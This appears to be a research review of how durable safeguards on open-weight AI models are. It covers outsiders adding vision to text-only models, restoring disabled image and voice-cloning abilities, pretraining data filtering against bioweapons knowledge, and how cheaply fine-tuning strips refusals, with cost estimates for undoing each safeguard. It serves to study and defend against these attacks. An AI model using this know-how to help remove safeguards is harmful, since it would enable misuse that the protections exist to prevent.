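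Without image input, GLM-5.2 would probably score between about 22% and 56% on the revised full set, depending largely on how well its users can describe the images. The lower figure, which is close to the experts' average on the original full set, assumes that it gets all 172 image questions wrong. The higher figure is its score on the other 107 questions, and assumes that users describe every image perfectly and that the image questions are no harder than the others.

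### Describing a picture in words

Image input should help beginners more than experts, because the model can detect details that a beginner would leave out of a written description. An experienced virologist can write that most of the cells have come loose from the dish and that the liquid has turned cloudy. A beginner may not know which details matter, or may mistake something harmless for the cause of the problem.

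To measure this, researchers would have to ask a model the same question with the photograph and with a written description in its place. Suppose the model got 50% right with the photographs, 48% with an expert's descriptions and 30% with a beginner's. Losing image input would lower the score by two percentage points for the expert and 20 for the beginner. No published test of dangerous biology appears to make this comparison. Asking the question with neither photograph nor description would also be useful, since a model may sometimes work out the answer from the rest of the question.

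If beginners lose the most when a model can't take images, a limit on image input mainly hinders the people who already have the least chance of success. It would hinder people with laboratory training less, because they can describe what they see and recognise a bad answer. Beginners could also ask a separate image-reading model to describe the image.

Experts may still want a model to read some pictures, such as graphs from other people's research. They can usually type in the numbers behind their own graphs, but they may not have the numbers for these. During the GPT-5.5 assessment, SecureBio's specialists showed the model two figures from an unpublished study, and it interpreted both correctly and more completely than GPT-5.4 had.

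People also disagree about how useful any VCT score is for judging the risk of misuse. In AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), people who worked on the test call it a reasonable proxy for useful ability in virology, whether the user's purpose is good or bad. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, consider it much more informative than two other common biology tests because it draws on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. But they think low scores on such tests are better evidence about risk than high ones, because a model that does badly probably adds little risk, while one that does well may or may not help an amateur in a real laboratory.

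Ho and Berg's caution applies strongly to images. A model might identify contamination in a photograph, but its user would still need the manual skill to prevent it next time. Multiple-choice questions don't test that skill, even when they include a picture.

### Photographs from a real laboratory

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues comes closest to testing how people use photographs with models. All participants practised with models' image features before the researchers divided them into groups, and those given access to models could upload pictures throughout the eight weeks. About 60% of them did so at least once. The researchers couldn't count images sent to Claude, so the true share may be higher.

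People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is somewhat surprising, because growing cells depends partly on judging their health by eye, and cell culture was also the task models seemed to help with most. The group with models succeeded at it about six days sooner on average.

The result is weak evidence that photographs don't help. Participants chose how many to send, and those whose cells were dying may have sent the most. If so, those problems could hide a real benefit from the photographs. The estimate was also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

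In another task, molecular cloning, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and join them. Models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These were mistakes in handling text, so a photograph of the workbench would not have corrected them.

A better trial would add a group whose models accept only text, but it would need many more people. The 14-point difference in cell-culture success between people with and without models fell just short of statistical significance. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many people in each group, and the effect of images alone could well be even smaller.

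Zhang and colleagues gave novices questions from the VCT. The novices' average score rose from 5% without models to 28% with them, but the researchers did not report separate results for questions with images.

### Screens and other pictures

A model that reads images can also operate a computer by looking at the screen and deciding where to click. This adds little for hacking, because text-only models can already attack networks through typed commands.

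Much computer work in biology is similar. Reflection AI gave models a DNA design task with ten target sequences, and the models worked on it by writing and running code. Three models, including GLM-5.2, succeeded in every scored attempt, and Beam succeeded in 23 of 28. In a SecureBio test, a model writes a program to control a laboratory robot that measures and mixes liquids, so some physical equipment can also be controlled through text.

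Reading the screen helps a model more with programs that people can operate only by clicking, such as the software that comes with some laboratory instruments. The model could then use more programs without help, but a user who is present can do the clicking and report the result.

Whether image input makes a model comply with harmful requests more often depends on the model and can change from one version to the next.

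A written description is a poorer substitute for an image when the harm depends on details the user hasn't noticed. For example, a stalker might give a model a photograph and ask where it was taken. The answer could depend on a road sign in the background or the style of a building, and a stalker who knew which details to describe might not need the model. Restricting models to text could therefore be more of an obstacle here than in virology, where models can already answer many of the important questions from text.

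## Whether a text-only limit lasts after release

In July 2026 Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, released a version of Z.ai's text-only GLM-5.2 that could also read images. Z.ai was not involved. Anyone who downloads a model can attempt the same, so a text-only limit protects the public only to the extent that the missing ability is hard to add. The difficulty depends partly on whether the developer never trained the ability, disabled it, or withheld a component.

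### How a language model gains sight

Most models that read images have three parts. A vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers describing what it shows. A projector converts those lists into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the user's question together, as if they were one passage of text. If E is the encoder, P the projector and f the language model, then:

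answer = f(P(E(image)), question)

Developers usually train the encoder and the language model together on pictures and text. In an older method, they train only the projector and leave the other two parts unchanged. Early systems built this way scored 34% or less on MMMU, a set of university-level exam questions with pictures, and researchers blamed the projector's small size. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten applied this method to much larger language models in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which covers the company's version of GLM-5.2.

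They also tested which part of the system recognises objects. The projector's output already separated an object from its background with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 78 layers of GLM-5.2 added at most 0.03. The encoder therefore seems to do most of the recognising. Moonshot and Google both publish good encoders, so although Z.ai had limited GLM-5.2 to text, it had no control over the part a downloader most needed.

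### GLM-5.2 with sight

Baseten added vision to GLM-5.2 by taking the encoder from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and training a projector with about 50 million parameters, less than 0.01% of GLM-5.2's 744 billion. Baseten's *GLM 5.2 With Vision* reported a score of 55% on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, and called this equivalent to Claude 4.5 Haiku. The model sometimes recognised people it had never seen in this training. It named Stephen Hawking correctly in 26% of attempts, although his name appeared nowhere in the data. People who add vision to a model therefore don't need to supply examples of everything they want it to recognise.

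Baseten's *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*, the public download page for the version with vision, reports that all of the original GLM-5.2's weights are unchanged, so the model should handle text exactly as before. The download takes up about 757 gigabytes and needs eight high-end processors, but the text model accounts for nearly all of that. Someone who can already run GLM-5.2 would therefore pay very little more to run the version with vision.

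The 55% score overstates how well the added sight works, because a model can answer some of the questions from their wording and general knowledge. In October, Lee and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 the same questions with and without the pictures, and did the same with NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra, another text model to which they had added sight. BLINK, the other test in the table, covers basic visual skills such as judging which of two objects is closer.

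| Test | Random guessing | GLM-5.2, no picture | GLM-5.2, with picture | Nemotron, no picture | Nemotron, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4% | 63.6% | 71.4% | 60.9% | 67.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2% | 42.3% | 56.8% | 39.7% | 56.9% |
| BLINK, one picture | 41.9% | 41.7% | 50.9% | 41.2% | 56.6% |
| BLINK, several pictures | 37.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% | 38.1% | 46.9% |

GLM-5.2 scored 14.5 points higher on MMMU-Pro with the pictures than without them. The pictures helped most when they contained information missing from the question's text. In accounting, for instance, the model's MMMU score rose from 37% to 57%. In art it fell from 63% to 57%, but with about 30 questions per subject, the difference is only two answers.

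GLM-5.2 was hardly better than chance at comparing several pictures, and 44.5% of its responses to those questions contained no usable answer. Lee and colleagues had trained the projector only on single pictures. Further training on 1,000 examples of matching points between two pictures raised the model's score on that task from 26% to 56% without lowering its scores on the other tasks. Someone who needs one visual skill may therefore be able to add it without improving the model's vision in general.

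The same small addition also works better with a better language model. With smaller Qwen3 models, the MMMU-Pro score rose from 32% at 4 billion parameters to 45% at 14 billion, then levelled off. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored 62.9% with images and 41.9% without them, under slightly different test settings. When Z.ai improves its text models, it therefore also improves the vision versions that other people make from them.

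### How added sight compares with sight built in

Outsiders have also added image input to OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The InternVL3.5 project, which makes open models for reading images, produced a version of the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, that Chou, Chen and colleagues (2025) were testing within two months of gpt-oss's release. The size table in *InternVL3.5-8B* lists a vision encoder of 0.3 billion parameters and a language model of 20.9 billion for this version. Before analysing its answers, Chou and colleagues had to clean up repetition loops and malformed responses in the outputs of this model and the one they compared it with.

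The Hugging Face publisher autotrust did the same for the larger gpt-oss-120b, without changing the language model. Another project, *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)*, was independent of Baseten and added image input to GLM-5.2 with an encoder from Google's Gemma 4. The table compares their MMMU scores with those that *InternVL3.5* (2025) reports for models trained to read images.

| Model | How it gained sight | MMMU score |
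|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (autotrust) | Added to an unchanged text model | 43.7% |
| GLM-5.2 (*GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)*) | Added to an unchanged text model | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B (Lee and colleagues) | Added to an unchanged text model | 63.0% |
| GLM-5.2 (Lee and colleagues) | Added to an unchanged text model | 71.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Trained to read images | 73.4% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | Trained to read images | 77.7% |

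The fairest comparison is between Qwen3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, because both use a language model of about 8 billion parameters. InternVL3.5-8B, which was trained to read images, scores about ten points higher. The gpt-oss-120b version scores 30 points lower than InternVL3.5-8B, so a large text model doesn't automatically interpret images well once somebody attaches an encoder.

The lowest scores are poor evidence of how well the models can see, though. Lee and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 without pictures on 805 of the 900 MMMU questions, and it answered about 512 correctly. Even if it had missed the other 95, it would have scored 57%, which is higher than the 52% that the independent GLM-5.2 project reported with pictures. The difference probably comes largely from test settings, such as how long each model could reason before answering. A more careful test of gpt-oss-120b might also give a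 higher score.

The same approach works for at least one other kind of input. In *Projector Is All You Train*, Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026) found that training a projector alone was enough for a language model to classify and describe three-dimensional objects. When they trained the language model as well, some of its existing abilities got worse.

Some systems avoid training the connection. In *Free the Language Model From the Vision Encoder* (2026), separate vision programs write a structured description of a street scene, and an ordinary text-only model answers questions from it. The language model never receives the image, so nothing in its weights could prevent this use. The model can use only the details that the description includes, just as it would if a person had typed the description.

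### Chameleon, whose image output Meta disabled

Meta released the text-output versions of Chameleon, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, on 18 June 2024 under a research-only licence. It left out image generation, citing remaining risks, and hoped outside researchers would use the released versions to design new ways of detecting and reducing such risks.

The *ANOLE* paper appeared on 8 July, 20 days later. It described restoring image generation in the smaller model by training it on 5,859 pictures, which changed fewer than 40 million parameters, or about 0.6% of the total. The training took about half an hour on eight processors. Such limited training could hardly have taught a model to generate images from scratch, so most of the ability must have survived in the weights that Meta published.

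The quality of the restored image output is less clear. The paper shows hand-picked pictures of a croissant beside a cup of coffee and of dinosaurs in Times Square, but it reports no measured scores and doesn't compare the results with those of the version Meta kept back. The researchers warned that they had given the image output no safety training. Meta had safety-tuned the text-only release, but that tuning evidently did not cover image output, which Meta had switched off. When outsiders restore a disabled ability, the developer can't decide which safeguards come with it.

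### Speech models without voice cloning

Developers of speech models have tried withholding a component more often than developers of language models have. They usually leave out the network that turns a recording into numbers describing the speaker, as Kyutai did with Kyutai TTS.

Kyutai preferred this to watermarks, partly because existing speech systems' watermarks did not survive routine audio processing in its early tests. ByteDance withheld the equivalent network for MegaTTS 3, citing security. It instead invited academic users to submit short recordings, which it would check before publishing the numbers for those voices.

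Somebody outside ByteDance then made a replacement for the missing network. *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*, a public demonstration that uses it, calls the result "by no means the best voice cloning solution", though good enough for some purposes. ByteDance could not check the recordings that people processed with the replacement.

In *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization*, Kim (2026) measured how well a similar limit held in SupertonicTTS, a speech model published with ten ready-made voices. Kim tried to recover the voices of 147 other people, then tested the results with speaker-verification software, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person. At its standard setting, the software accepted 52% of the recovered voices as the target speaker, compared with 1% of the ready-made voices and 99% of second recordings of the real speaker.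 Kim concluded that withholding the network "removed a convenience but not the capability".

That conclusion is right about SupertonicTTS, but the copies were imperfect. The software, at its strictest setting, accepted only 12% of them, compared with 95% of genuine recordings. Kim didn't test the copies on human listeners, so the study doesn't show how many relatives or colleagues such a voice would fool. It also covers only one speech model, and Kim notes that few systems withhold this component.

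Mistral's Voxtral TTS, released in March 2026, is a larger example. The complete system can clone a voice from three seconds of audio, according to Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* (2026). The open version has 20 fixed voices, and Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* directs people who want other voices to the company's own service. vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide from the makers of popular software for running models, confirms that voice cloning fails with the public weights because they lack the necessary network.

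Mistral's motive may have been commercial as much as protective. It charges for access through its own service, and the open version's licence forbids commercial use. Some developers complained about the lack of voice cloning. Those who wanted it could already use Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, released in January, which clones a voice from three seconds of audio and has a licence that permits commercial use, as Willison noted at the time.

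### Whether weaker copies and delays still help

Defenders of a text-only limit can reply that the restored abilities in these cases were mostly worse than the originals or than models built for the job. For some harms this could be decisive. A fraudster trying to get past strict voice verification gains little from an imitated voice that usually fails. For other harms a mediocre ability may be enough. For example, someone who wants to know what a warning light on a machine means doesn't need a model that can compare several photographs.

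Nobody has shown which of these describes dangerous laboratory work. The projects that added image input to GLM-5.2 tested it on exam questions and general pictures, so their scores don't measure how reliably it would interpret a photograph of dying cells. Testing the modified model on the image questions in the Virology Capabilities Test would be much more informative.

Misusers also have little reason to add poor vision to a text-only model while open models with built-in vision are available. Kimi K2.6, the source of Baseten's encoder, already reads images. Adding vision is worthwhile mainly when the text-only model is better at something else the user needs. This may explain why few people seem to use the altered versions. Hugging Face showed 24 downloads in a month for Baseten's main version of GLM-5.2 with vision and two for the gpt-oss-120b version. Altered versions could spread much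 further if a text-only model became far better than its rivals.

Even a temporary limit can help, since it gives platforms and banks time to prepare. Where the dates are known, the delay was short. Outsiders restored Chameleon's image output within three weeks and added image input to GLM-5.2 within about two months. Kyutai's limit on voice cloning lasted longer, but Kyutai itself published a small model without that limit six months later. Mistral's restriction could not delay open models that clone a voice from three seconds of audio, because Qwen3-TTS already did so.

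A developer might instead publish its own projector and train restrictions into it, for example to stop the model from identifying strangers in photographs. Lee and colleagues expect such restrictions to be weak. If the language model itself is unchanged, the projector can influence it only as a prompt does, and a stronger prompt can override that influence.

### Why output may be harder to add than input

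A text-only language model can read an image once it is translated into a form the model can already process. There is no equivalent shortcut for producing images, because the model would have to determine what every part of the picture should look like, which it has not learned to do.

Training on text also seems to help little with learning to generate images. In *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining*, Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image generators from scratch on 100 million captioned pictures. When they used part of the same training budget for text alone, the pictures did not improve. Their generators had at most 4 billion parameters and made small images, so these results don't rule out a benefit from a much larger language model.

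*ANOLE* needed fewer than 6,000 pictures for Chameleon, while Chandrasegaran and colleagues used about 17,000 times as many. The two studies had different aims and measured quality differently, but a gap of that size suggests that an output limit lasts much better when the developer leaves image generation out of training rather than disabling it afterwards.

Even if a text-only limit lasts, it applies only to that model's weights. Chandrasegaran and colleagues built an image generator with 1.6 billion parameters that produced better pictures, by their measure, than a system that relied on a pretrained language model and used 275 times as much computing in total. If good image generators don't need a large language model, someone who wants fake pictures has little reason to train GLM-5.2 to make them.

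## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

Developers can remove documents about dangerous subjects, such as dangerous viruses, from the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous answers. Refusal training leaves those answers in the model's weights, where someone who removes the refusals can get at them. After filtering, someone who wants to misuse the model has to teach it the subject or supply the missing information with each question. Image generation is likewise harder to restore when a developer leaves it out of training than when the developer trains it and then switches it off.

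Developers can also try to erase a subject from a finished model. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that current methods fail after a few steps of further training. Filtering avoids this problem if the developer can find the documents to remove.

### How a filter works

A training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter with two stages. The first stage searched every document for words and phrases that a language model had picked out of 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to a shorter account, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, from EleutherAI, the research group behind the study. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, went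 straight into the training set.

The second stage is a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to recognise dangerous biology. It reads only the documents that the word search has flagged and estimates how likely each one is to be about that subject. The filter discards documents that score above a chosen threshold. A hospital's advice on hand-washing might mention pathogens several times and still pass. This stage used about 0.83% as much computation as training the main language model.

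The filter's threshold is a compromise between removing dangerous documents and keeping useful ones. Suppose a million documents include 1,000 dangerous ones, and a filter catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would remove 950 dangerous documents and about 20,000 useful ones, and leave 50 dangerous ones in place. A lower threshold would catch some of those 50 but remove thousands more useful documents. Most of the useful documents lost would be on neighbouring subjects. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that when Anthropic tried removing material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, overly strict filters did most of their damage to ordinary chemistry and biology.

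Chen and colleagues compared six ways of recognising dangerous documents. The most accurate on their test documents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the whole training set. They tried it as a second check after a cheaper classifier, but the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the filter did poorly because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones used for testing. A developer may therefore find out that a filter works badly only after paying to train a model on the filtered data.

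The best filter tested lowered the model's score on questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. The model's scores on the harmless tests did not fall significantly.

Rathi and Radford discarded less harmless text by filtering individual words and pieces of words instead of whole documents. An article on hydroponic farming might mention salmonella in a single sentence, and their method hides that sentence's medical terms from training while keeping the rest of the article. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For the same loss of medical knowledge, their method did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than removing whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, became so poor at medical text that an unfiltered model could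 match it with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, an unfiltered model needed about one thirtieth of the computation to match the result.

### The "Deep Ignorance" experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the strictest version, they skipped the second filtering stage and removed every document that the word search had flagged, or 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a shorter final part. For a milder version, they used both filtering stages in the final part and removed 5.0% of its documents.

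The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons but not dangerous in themselves. The test has a serious flaw, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made another version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and still did worse than the unfiltered model on the ordinary multiple-choice version. Filtering did not appear to reduce performance outside biology.

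The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by further training the models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models had improved but still had much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. Further training on ordinary text, which can accidentally weaken other safeguards, did not restore any of it.

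This is a large improvement over earlier methods, but the computing for such an attack costs very little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of these training runs would cost about $50, and that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The second figure may be too low, since the filtered models hadn't fully caught up when the experiment ended, but even ten times that cost would deter very few people.

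O'Brien and colleagues expect the documents to be the bigger obstacle. WMDP's questions and accompanying text cost more than $200,000 to produce, and assembling a collection of truly dangerous material might take rarer expertise. They acknowledge that nobody knows how good such a collection would have to be.

Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding a second safeguard after training helped, but no combination of safeguards they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant text.

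In 2025 the researchers thought this weakness mattered little, because someone who can find the right paper can read it without a model. The study's first author, O'Brien, now worries that the study was too optimistic and that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution. In an online post, O'Brien (2026) describes getting "tremendous uplift" from AI agents at programming, despite already knowing how to program. A person who has the documents may likewise gain a lot from an agent that can read them all and plan from them.

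O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen filtering by adding documents containing deliberately false biology, hoping to make the correct facts harder to learn later. The false documents gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that exposure to biological vocabulary helped the models guess.

### Why OpenAI found no clear effect

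OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company reused the weapons filters it had built for GPT-4o and roughly halved the usual share of several biology datasets in the training data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general tests of science and mathematics but was trained without the cut in biology data. They trained both models to stop refusing and gave them the same biology tests. The two models performed about equally, although gpt-oss should have scored lower if the cut had worked.

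This conflicts with "Deep Ignorance" less than it seems. If 40 documents explain a fact, halving the data leaves about 20, which may be plenty for a capable model, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their filter caught. The comparison also tests only the halving. Since the weapons filters came from GPT-4o, o4-mini's training data may have gone through them too, in which case its scores can't show whether the filters worked.

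The two OpenAI models probably differ in other ways, and some unrelated strength of gpt-oss could have hidden a loss in biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained matching models that differed mainly in their data, so their experiment is much better evidence of what filtering does. But they tested knowledge of specialised facts, while OpenAI's tests included tasks such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which a strong model may be able to work out from general biology. Filtering may do less to prevent that kind of reasoning.

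Casper and colleagues think the success of filtering may depend heavily on how a developer does it, and complain that developers rarely publish how much data they removed. Casper and O'Brien led the "Deep Ignorance" study, so they aren't neutral. OpenAI suggested that attackers may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology data, which is plausible only because the original filtering seems to have kept so little knowledge out of the model.

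### Larger models and missed documents

Two studies from 2026 examined how the effect of filtering changes with model size. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and filtered out virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the little-used programming language Lisp. In both studies, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves at every subject mainly by learning how language works, which it can do from any text, while a larger model has already learned that and needs virology text to improve further at virology.

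Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, though, far more than 5 billion. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses, or from a few examples in a prompt. It might also reconstruct the missing facts from the chemistry and biology left in the training data. O'Brien expects strict filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve.

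Missed documents matter even in small models. Roland and colleagues repeated their experiment with only half the data labeled, so the filter missed many documents on the forbidden subjects. The resulting models knew about as much of those subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training.

Modular training, which confines each sensitive subject to a removable part of the network, did better in the same test, with a figure of 60%. Once a part begins to specialise in a subject, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns about that subject from unlabelled documents. The method also produces models with and without each subject in one training run, whereas filtering needs a separate run for every version.

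Developers' own filtering remains limited or poorly documented. In a 2025 review, the UK AI Security Institute noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had mentioned filtering harmful content, but that outsiders didn't know their current methods or how well they worked. Reflection AI filtered personal data and "not safe for work" content out of the training data for Beam, its open-weight model of November 2026, but put off filters aimed at individual harms until future models.

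### Models of proteins and genomes

Some open-weight models are trained on biological sequences instead of sentences. A protein model is trained on the chains of amino acids that make up proteins, and can predict how a change in the chain will affect what a protein does. Scientists use such models to design medicines, but the models might also help someone alter a virus. Developers have usually guarded against this by filtering the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

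The effect of such exclusions is hard to measure without an unfiltered model for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues therefore trained matching pairs of protein models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and removed viral proteins from the training data of one model in each pair. In the largest pair, the filtered model's predictions about mutations in viral proteins were clearly worse, while its predictions about other proteins were almost unaffected. The filtered models' predictions about viral mutations improved with size, but only 36% as much as the unfiltered models' did. However, most of the lost accuracy was on proteins from a single family of viruses, and for some other families the filter made almost no difference.

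Training the filtered models on the proteins left out of their training data restored nearly all of the lost ability and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Larger models cost more to restore, so cost might become an obstacle for much larger ones. Most of the data in this field is already public, so obtaining it is not an obstacle.

The study is limited because the researchers trained each model only once and measured prediction rather than the ability to cause harm. Removing one group of viruses from the training data had little effect on predictions about other groups, so the models evidently needed data on a particular family to predict it well. This suggests that laboratories could also defend against misuse by restricting access to new data on the most dangerous viruses, since a model's other knowledge might not make up for the gap.

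### Which subjects a developer can filter

Filtering seems to work best on specialised knowledge. It seems less suited to preventing offensive language, because a model can insult someone without knowing any unusual facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model needs some exposure to such behaviour to learn to avoid it, whereas it can do without the small number of documents that technical knowledge comes from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

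Hacking is far harder to separate from useful work than virology is. To repair a flaw in a program, a programmer has to understand how an intruder could exploit it, and a public report of the flaw often explains both the repair and the exploit. A developer could remove guides to breaking into networks, but the model would still learn how software works and fails from ordinary code and bug reports. With a command line, it could test its ideas until one succeeded. Removing the code as well would ruin the product, because far more customers would notice if a model couldn't program than if it knew nothing about dangerous viruses. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives coding as its example of an ability that is commercially valuable and open to misuse.

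*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) gives some direct evidence that harmless and dangerous knowledge overlap. It tests a related method, which marks dangerous passages in further training instead of deleting them. In biology, general text was enough to preserve the model's other abilities. In cybersecurity, the researchers had to add 4,173 documents about the field, because harmless security knowledge is so similar to the hazardous kind that the model tends to refuse legitimate questions.

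Roland and colleagues made their models worse at cybersecurity while largely preserving general ability. But their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, and they measured how well the models predicted such text. A model could do badly on this measure and still find flaws in real programs. According to O'Brien, Moonshot said it had filtered the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to reduce the model's hacking ability, but the company's own tests showed weak results. The released model still matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. O'Brien thinks hacking ability may be hard to separate from general ability but considers the question worth studying, having once expected biology to be just as hard.

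### Pictures, diagrams and audio

"Deep Ignorance" and the studies by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues all used only text. Casper and colleagues list filtering across languages and modalities among the field's unsolved problems. A filter based on a list of English terms will miss a paper in Korean, a scanned page, a labelled diagram or a recorded lecture, any of which might contain the same information as a document the filter has deleted.

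Developers could filter some audio and images with existing tools, by transcribing speech and extracting text from images, then running the result through the usual text filter. Catching a diagram that shows how to arrange equipment without naming it would require an image classifier trained on examples labeled by experts. Video may be the hardest case, because it shows the hands-on technique that papers leave out. It is unknown whether a model can learn such skills from video well enough to teach them.

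For image generators, even perfect filtering may not be enough. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes generators trained on data after researchers removed every image their safety filter flagged. In one set of tests, 16.6% of one generator's outputs were still unsafe, and further training on only safe images raised the figure to 25.3%. A generator can perhaps assemble a violent or sexual scene from harmless parts, much as a language model can compose an insult from ordinary words. Filtering is still worth doing because it caused no consistent loss of image quality, but it protects less here than it seems to for specialised biology.

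A developer that trains a model on text, images, audio and video therefore has to filter all four, because the model could learn from one what was removed from the others. The developer would also need tests that include pictures, such as the image questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, because the written questions in WMDP-Bio might not reveal what a model had learned from diagrams. Training on text alone leaves less to filter and test. This is a modest safety argument for text-only models, and it doesn't depend on preventing people from adding vision later.

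Adding vision to a filtered text model might not restore much of the missing knowledge either. Baseten's version of GLM-5.2 could name Stephen Hawking in a photograph because the language model had already learned who he was. A model trained on no text about a virus might receive a clear description of infected cells from its vision encoder and still generate little useful information about them. No published experiment appears to have tested this. A user could supply the missing facts by photographing a textbook page, just as they could by pasting in the text.

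## Making models resist harmful fine-tuning

A developer can filter data only before training a model, and filtering doesn't stop anyone from removing the model's refusals. Researchers have also tried to build safeguards that survive further training. They use the term "tamper resistance" for the effort needed to undo a safeguard by altering a model's weights.

### Why refusals come off so easily

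Before refusal training, a model can already distinguish a dangerous request from an ordinary one. Refusal training connects that recognition to a refusal but leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that the connection depends heavily on a few directions in the weights, mostly in the last layers of the network. Further training can easily disturb this connection.

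Researchers compared a model's internal state, layer by layer, before and after fine-tuning that had weakened its refusals. Afterwards, the signal for refusing was still there and grew through the layers, but the signal for complying now grew earlier and ended up stronger. A few safety examples were enough to bring the refusals back. Even a fixed refusal-style phrase, without retraining, halved the rate of harmful answers. A phrase can't teach a model what is dangerous, so the model must still have been able to recognise harmful requests.

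*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises earlier studies which found that refusal training mainly affects the first few words of a reply and a small share of the parameters. A model may also drift back towards what it learned in its main training, which involved far more data.

### Losing safeguards by accident

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 ordinary, harmless examples. Models that had answered almost no harmful requests then answered up to 85.7% of them, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records could therefore end up with a useful assistant that has lost most of its refusals, and nobody would notice unless they tested for it.

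Choosing the fine-tuning examples more carefully may not help. Guo and colleagues found that random examples and those that conflict little with the safety training did about as much damage as the few unusual, high-conflict examples that some researchers had blamed. Two gentler ways of training reduced the early damage but protected less as the amount of data grew. The more practical remedy is to test refusals after any fine-tuning and add some safety examples if they have weakened, though this works only for people who want to keep the refusals.

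### How to measure resistance

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, want claims about AI safeguards to be as specific about the attacker and the tools as the ratings on some safes. Such a rating certifies that an expert with common burglary tools would need at least 15 minutes to get in. A full rating for a language model would state how much data, computing power and skill someone needs to undo its safeguards.

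Most studies instead count training steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and its weights change slightly. A step count says little about the difficulty until someone puts a price on it:

cost of removal = (steps × cost per step) + cost of data + cost of skilled work

The filtered "Deep Ignorance" models resisted 10,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning. A blog post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that those steps cost about $200. The data may cost much more if an attacker needs specialised documents, but a few dozen examples are enough to remove ordinary refusals. Attackers also need less skill as AI agents become able to do more of the engineering.

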